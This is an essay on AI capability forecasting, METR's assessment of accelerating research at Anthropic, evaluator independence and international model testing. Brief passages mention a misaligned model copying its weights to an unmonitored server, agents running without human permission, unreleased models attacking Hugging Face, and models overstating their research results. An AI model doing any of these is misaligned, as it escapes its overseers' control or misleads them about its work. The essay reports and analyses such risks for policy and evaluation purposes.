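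Forecasters who expected very rapid progress made the opposite error in 2025, overestimating what models would be able to do by August. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published that April, models score 85% on a test of software repairs by August. Models had actually reached 75%, according to a discussion started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours plausible by the same month, meaning that a model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours.

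Many people who follow AI closely underestimated its progress in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it exceeds about 40 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

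| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | Too slow |
| Experts, 2022: the same | 8.6% | Happened | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: software repair score, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | Reached in early 2026 | Slightly too fast |
| *I underestimated AI capabilities again*: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by autumn | Too slow |
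| *METR time horizons now 10x year*: growth in 2026 or 2027 | Slower | No slowdown by November 2026 | Too slow so far |
| Greenblatt: speed-up of AI research, 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at one company | Too slow |

The fourth row shows how quickly a judgment about a forecast can become outdated. In August 2025 a commenter in the discussion tdo started took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's curve, and could not see how any model would reach eight times that within the year. None did, but Naam puts Mythos Preview at four hours, only months later than the scenario predicted. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between. The scenario's curve also keeps getting steeper. It predicted that by late 2026 models would be able to do tasks that take people months, and they are again well short of that.

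No group of forecasters has been reliably the most accurate. On the Olympiad question alone, an official should favour the experts over the other group by nearly 4 to 1. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave the higher probability that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The kind of question seems to matter more than who answered it. Most forecasters have underestimated progress on tests that a model takes alone and that a program or fixed answer key can mark, but they overestimated it in the biology trial, where inexperienced people had to use the model's advice. Sceptics would be wrong to conclude from that trial that experts exaggerate AI progress in general, and worried scientists would be wrong to treat every surprising benchmark result as a reason to expect disaster sooner.

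### Whether the trend is speeding up

All the dates in the extrapolation assume a constant doubling time. If AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, each doubling could take less time than the last. If each takes 10% less time, starting from 3.6 months, a horizon of a working year would arrive in January 2028 instead of May. If each takes 10% more time, because chips or ideas become scarce, it would arrive in October 2028.

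METR's published estimates of the doubling time have fallen from seven months to 3.6, but part of the fall came from changing the test. When METR moved to its larger task set in January, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which was within the old estimate's margin of error. METR had found that a constant doubling time fitted its early results better than an accelerating curve, but those results ended in March 2025, before any feedback loop is likely to have had much effect.

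The AI Futures Project sees the recent evidence as a sign of acceleration. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median date given by the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's forecasts became slightly shorter again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The big change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the group's forecasters in that update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was METR's estimate for Anthropic.

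Results have been less impressive in tests of whether AI can do the research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

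METR had run a similar test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain. Six models started from an already highly optimized record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The best horizon was $3,300, which is small for a research project but up from zero for the older models.

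These findings are compatible with faster progress at the companies. A model that cannot invent a method may still write the code for a hundred experiments that a person has designed, which could speed up research considerably. People at Anthropic told METR's staff that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI therefore differ mainly over what comes next. Models still do badly at the judgement they would need to move from assisting researchers to doing research independently, and no trend yet shows how fast that judgement is improving. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. If they are right, the pace of progress depends more on investors than on a feedback loop, and could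 fall if funding runs short.

Epoch AI's test would be worth repeating on every new generation of models, using a human method that they cannot have read about. A rise in scores from 15% to near 100% would be hard for sceptics to dismiss. If scores stayed low while the companies' overall progress kept accelerating, sceptics should worry for a different reason, because that would suggest that AI can speed up research without inventing methods.

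### How far ahead tests can see, and the case for testing earlier

Current tests seem useful for forecasting about a year ahead on software and hacking tasks that a program can check. On METR's latest trend, the best models passed a 24-hour horizon around June 2026, half a year earlier than the median forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. *AI 2027*'s figure for the end of 2025 was off by a few months. That is accurate enough to plan with, though it rests on very few cases. For work that depends heavily on judgement, the same tests do little more than describe what models can do now, and they don't predict how many people will attempt an attack.

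Several models now come out each year, so an evaluation done at launch soon describes an old model. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI keeps advancing quickly, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. They also want governments to decide beforehand which observations would make them rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or doing more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could meet the software condition in the first half of 2027, at least on clean tasks and at 50% reliability.

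Testing before release may also come too late. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer could discover a misuse danger after training and decide not to release the model. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or while the company's own staff use it, for example by copying its weights to an unmonitored server. The July break-ins made this less hypothetical, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The attack happened while that model was being tested, so the test environment has to be secure too.

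Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals as it trains, test each copy, and pause if a warning ability appears. It can test again before staff start to use the finished model. For an ability that is improving quickly, this shortens the gap between tests from the time between releases to a few weeks, which partly answers the objection that a dangerous ability could arrive between two tests. METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, so testing every copy would require quicker tests, with the full set reserved for copies that show a jump in ability.

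Tests run partway through training can underestimate a model because it has not yet had the later training that teaches it to use tools and work through long tasks. It may fail at something the finished version will do easily. A low score at this stage is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a low score at the end, and a developer that relied on it could be falsely reassured when it would lose the least by stopping.

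## Who runs the tests and whose results are believed

Testing a model during training requires access to the company building it, and so far the companies have mostly decided who gets that access. This affects who believes the results. A sceptic has little reason to react to an alarming report, and a worried person can dismiss a reassuring one, if they suspect the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests showed.

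Bayes' rule shows how much distrust of an evaluator weakens a test result as evidence. Suppose a test is perfect, so it always detects a danger that exists, but a reader thinks the evaluator might report a danger that doesn't exist because of bias, a mistake or pressure from whoever pays. For that reader, the likelihood ratio of an alarming report is 1 divided by the probability that the evaluator would report a danger if none existed.

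| Reader's estimate of the chance of a false alarm | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |

The test is already perfect, so a better one would not change this reader's view any further, but a second evaluator might. If each evaluator has a 50% chance of a false alarm and their errors are unrelated, two evaluators give a combined likelihood ratio of 4, and four give 16.

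### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be independent of developers in some respects but not others. Money is the most obvious issue, since an evaluator that charges developers has a reason to please them. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

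Donors can raise suspicion too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that many evaluation groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on existential risk, and that their boards and staffs overlap. If he is right, the groups' errors may be related, and agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than their number implies, though this does not make any of their findings wrong.

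It also matters who chooses the tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own tests and reasoning from those in which outsiders apply different methods. Outsiders who only check the developer's work can catch a faulty score, but the developer still decides which dangers to look for. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and says some of this work is open-ended testing in which the testers use their own methods.

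Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. This makes a low score less reassuring, even if the evaluator is honest. Evaluators also need to be able to talk to the developer's staff. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

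Companies can also affect what evaluators publish. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

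Finally, a result is easier to believe if someone else can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability and access conflict because anyone can rerun a public test on a model they can download, but the most revealing evidence about a new model is usually inside the company, where only people the company invites can see it.

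### Who does the testing now

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | Complete | The developer |
| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | More limited than METR's so far | Faculty has fewer rights than METR so far |
| METR, at Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
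| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to, or the whole model if it is open-weight | The institute |
| Specialists working for the European Commission | The EU | The Commission can demand it | The Commission |

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, but readers have to trust a company's judgement of its own product. Government institutes choose their own tests and do not depend on developers' fees, but they still need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release.

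In the United States this cooperation is voluntary. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, signatories of a letter published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the government had a limited view of frontier models and had "not yet released a clear process" for evaluating them. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that no uniform rules govern these arrangements and that the companies have more power than the evaluators.

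The European Commission has the strongest legal position because, under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. METR and other outside groups give technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer can comply while giving much less access than an evaluator would want.

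### The open letter and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent" and keep full editorial control.
- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
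- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and companies should redact only to protect a few critical interests, for a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff.

The signatories include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects it to transform the world within a few years. People who disagree that much about the danger can evidently still agree on who should measure it. But the signatories also include the heads of several organizations that could be hired as evaluators, so not all of them are disinterested.

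As minimum conditions for independence, the letter's signatories ask that no frontier AI company own or govern the evaluator, that the company and the evaluator have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. Anthropic announced its first embedded partner on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

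This arrangement appears to fail the condition about other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture, in which the two companies formed an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models that its subsidiary, Faculty, will evaluate. A favourable report from Faculty would persuade few sceptics for this reason, although a critical one would be more credible.

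Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the work is too urgent to wait for a better source of money, and that pooled or government funds should pay for it in the long run. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can admit other evaluators. The money would also buy a great deal of testing. Anthropic's minimum share alone averages $200 million a year, nearly three times the commitments that METR had just raised.

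A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses evaluators instead of publishing everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company is developing three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the next level can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, and they can publicly object to the redactions. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much more access, though not to customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

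SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and if the review is favourable, readers will not know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that even the highest level of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, lets Anthropic decide which evaluators to invite in future. He also objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Rules could fix those omissions, but they can do much less about an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report, unless someone other than the developer chooses the next evaluator.

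### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test of such access so far is a study that began before the embedded programme. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

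METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

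When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in its May review of an earlier Anthropic report that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A twelvefold gain for individuals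 is also hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress, unless most of the extra work adds little or something else slows the research.

The assessment revealed the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders could not have found for themselves. Those scores made it much harder to argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

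Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was true of the central estimate but misleading, and METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration.

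METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The redactions

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public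 has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the evidence would help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give rivals a "roadmap", increasing the risks METR worries about. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

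His argument is reasonable, because a published recipe for faster research would be useful to every competitor. Even sharing secrets with evaluators carries some risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that it alone decided which details were dangerous, and those details could also be embarrassing or commercially valuable. The open letter's signatories would accept redactions that protect intellectual property or public safety, but only for a limited time.

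METR disclosed two other complications. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders cannot know whether it would have been unfavorable to Anthropic. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

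### What an outsider can conclude

The redactions hide the reasons for METR's conclusions more than the conclusions themselves. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not force it to announce a finding that contradicted the hidden evidence. An outsider who trusts METR can therefore accept that progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The claim that AI caused most of the increase is weaker, because METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot properly assess the hidden evidence about bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the next generation of models will arrive even faster.

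Someone who distrusts METR can still judge its finding by the circumstances. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding does not seem to reflect a prior bias. METR had also publicly criticized an Anthropic risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it deeper access anyway. But that is only one case, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future because it is willing to criticize redactions.

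Anthropic's agreement with many of METR's conclusions is harder to interpret. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, so a sceptic could see the report as advertising. But the finding also contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's own August report, and it made the company appear to be advancing quickly just as its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

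A second group could make the result more persuasive by checking the secret evidence without publishing it. For example, a government institute that receives no money from METR's donors could read the unredacted evidence and say only whether it agrees. If a sceptic thought each group had an independent 50% chance of reporting acceleration whether or not it was real, agreement between them would double the likelihood ratio from 2 to 4. The open letter's signatories similarly call for several evaluators who can publish their differences.

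### Joint tests between governments

Governments have a trust problem too, and allied governments have tried to reduce it by testing the same models together. The international network of government institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members then were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked about a given text. Small differences in how they ran the tests affected the scores. In early 2025 Singapore led a second exercise, in which members sent harmful requests to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The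 models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. AI and human graders disagreed about some answers, so scores depended partly on the choice of grader. The third exercise, later that year, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

The clearest disagreement came when American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best other model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. On the apprentice-level ones, o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. So o1 ranked first in only one of the two tests, although the two governments were cooperating closely and had access to the same model.

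The two institutes used different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. But a government that had seen only one of the results would have misjudged how firm it was. If allies can differ this much, a rival that disputes a foreign institute's score may have scientific as well as political reasons.

The network has since worked on common methods. Its members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is meant to find out before they design or run it, according to AISI's summary of their discussions. This addresses one cause of the trouble, since two institutes that both set out to measure "cyber capability" may choose quite different tasks. They are more likely to get comparable answers if both ask whether a model can take over a small company network.

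### Secret tests and the position of China

The early joint exercises mostly covered subjects that members could discuss openly. The tests that matter most for national security are harder to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus contains some of the knowledge the tester wants to keep from attackers. It can also reveal what a government knows about its own weaknesses. But if the questions are kept secret, foreign scientists cannot judge whether they were fair.

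China remains outside the network. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. That July, Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". Western and Chinese testers look for many of the same abilities but work separately.

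The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. The strongest Chinese models are often open-weight, so CAISI and AISI could run Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 themselves without asking the Chinese government. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese scientists can at best test the commercial versions with the safeguards on. The versions with the most dangerous abilities go only to approved users. China's minister of state security has warned that Anthropic's Mythos endangers his country's infrastructure, but his government has no way to measure that danger independently, and the US government has little reason to help.

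The two governments could build some trust without exchanging secret tests. Each could write its own version of a test to a common specification and run it on the same open-weight model. If the scores matched, each side would have some reason to believe the other's results on models it could not examine. If they differed, as the American and British scores for o1 did, scientists would at least learn about the problem from a model whose abilities are not secret. Singapore, which belongs to the network and hosts Chinese researchers at its AI safety conferences, would be a natural place to compare the results.

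### Bodies that turn results into scientific judgement

A politician who cannot judge a test needs to know what scientists as a group think of it. Several bodies offer to provide this, but they do different jobs.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by governments | A survey of published research, without policy recommendations | The United States did not back the 2026 edition |
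| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | An annual assessment of opportunities and risks | It covers only non-military AI, and the United States voted against the appointments |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and institutes, including American and Chinese ones | A list of research priorities | It does not estimate how large the risks are |
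| NeurIPS, as proposed | AI researchers who attend or publish at the conference | Statements of what the field agrees on | Nobody has tried it |

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most thorough of these on dangerous capabilities. It describes disagreements without trying to resolve them, which is honest but leaves governments to decide which side is right. The UN panel has a broader claim to speak for the world, because nearly every state had a vote on its members. American opposition weakens that claim on frontier AI, where it would be most useful, since most of the strongest models are American.

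American and Chinese developers have both stayed in the Singapore process, probably because it requires less agreement. Scientists can agree that a problem needs research without agreeing on how dangerous it is. The participants still agreed on the limits of current tests.

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher then at Stanford, argued in 2025 that these efforts collect and summarize evidence but that nothing exists to form a consensus from it. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, do this, starting with pilots that borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He anticipated the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not a conference's business. A more serious difficulty is that the conference attracts few virologists or intelligence analysts, though the people who build language models know a lot about what the next one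 may be able to do. Many of its leading contributors also work for the companies whose models are in question.

All of these bodies also depend mainly on published research. If a developer redacts the best evidence of how fast its models are improving, as Anthropic did, a panel of 40 scientists knows no more than any other reader of METR's report. To do better, governments would have to negotiate access for a few scientists acceptable to both the developers and rival states.

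In the meantime, a conference such as NeurIPS could survey researchers without access to confidential information. It could ask thousands of them for forecasts on a few precise questions before a major test result came out, then ask the same people again afterwards. This would show how much the result had changed minds in the field, and whether the people who distrusted the evaluator had changed their forecasts at all.
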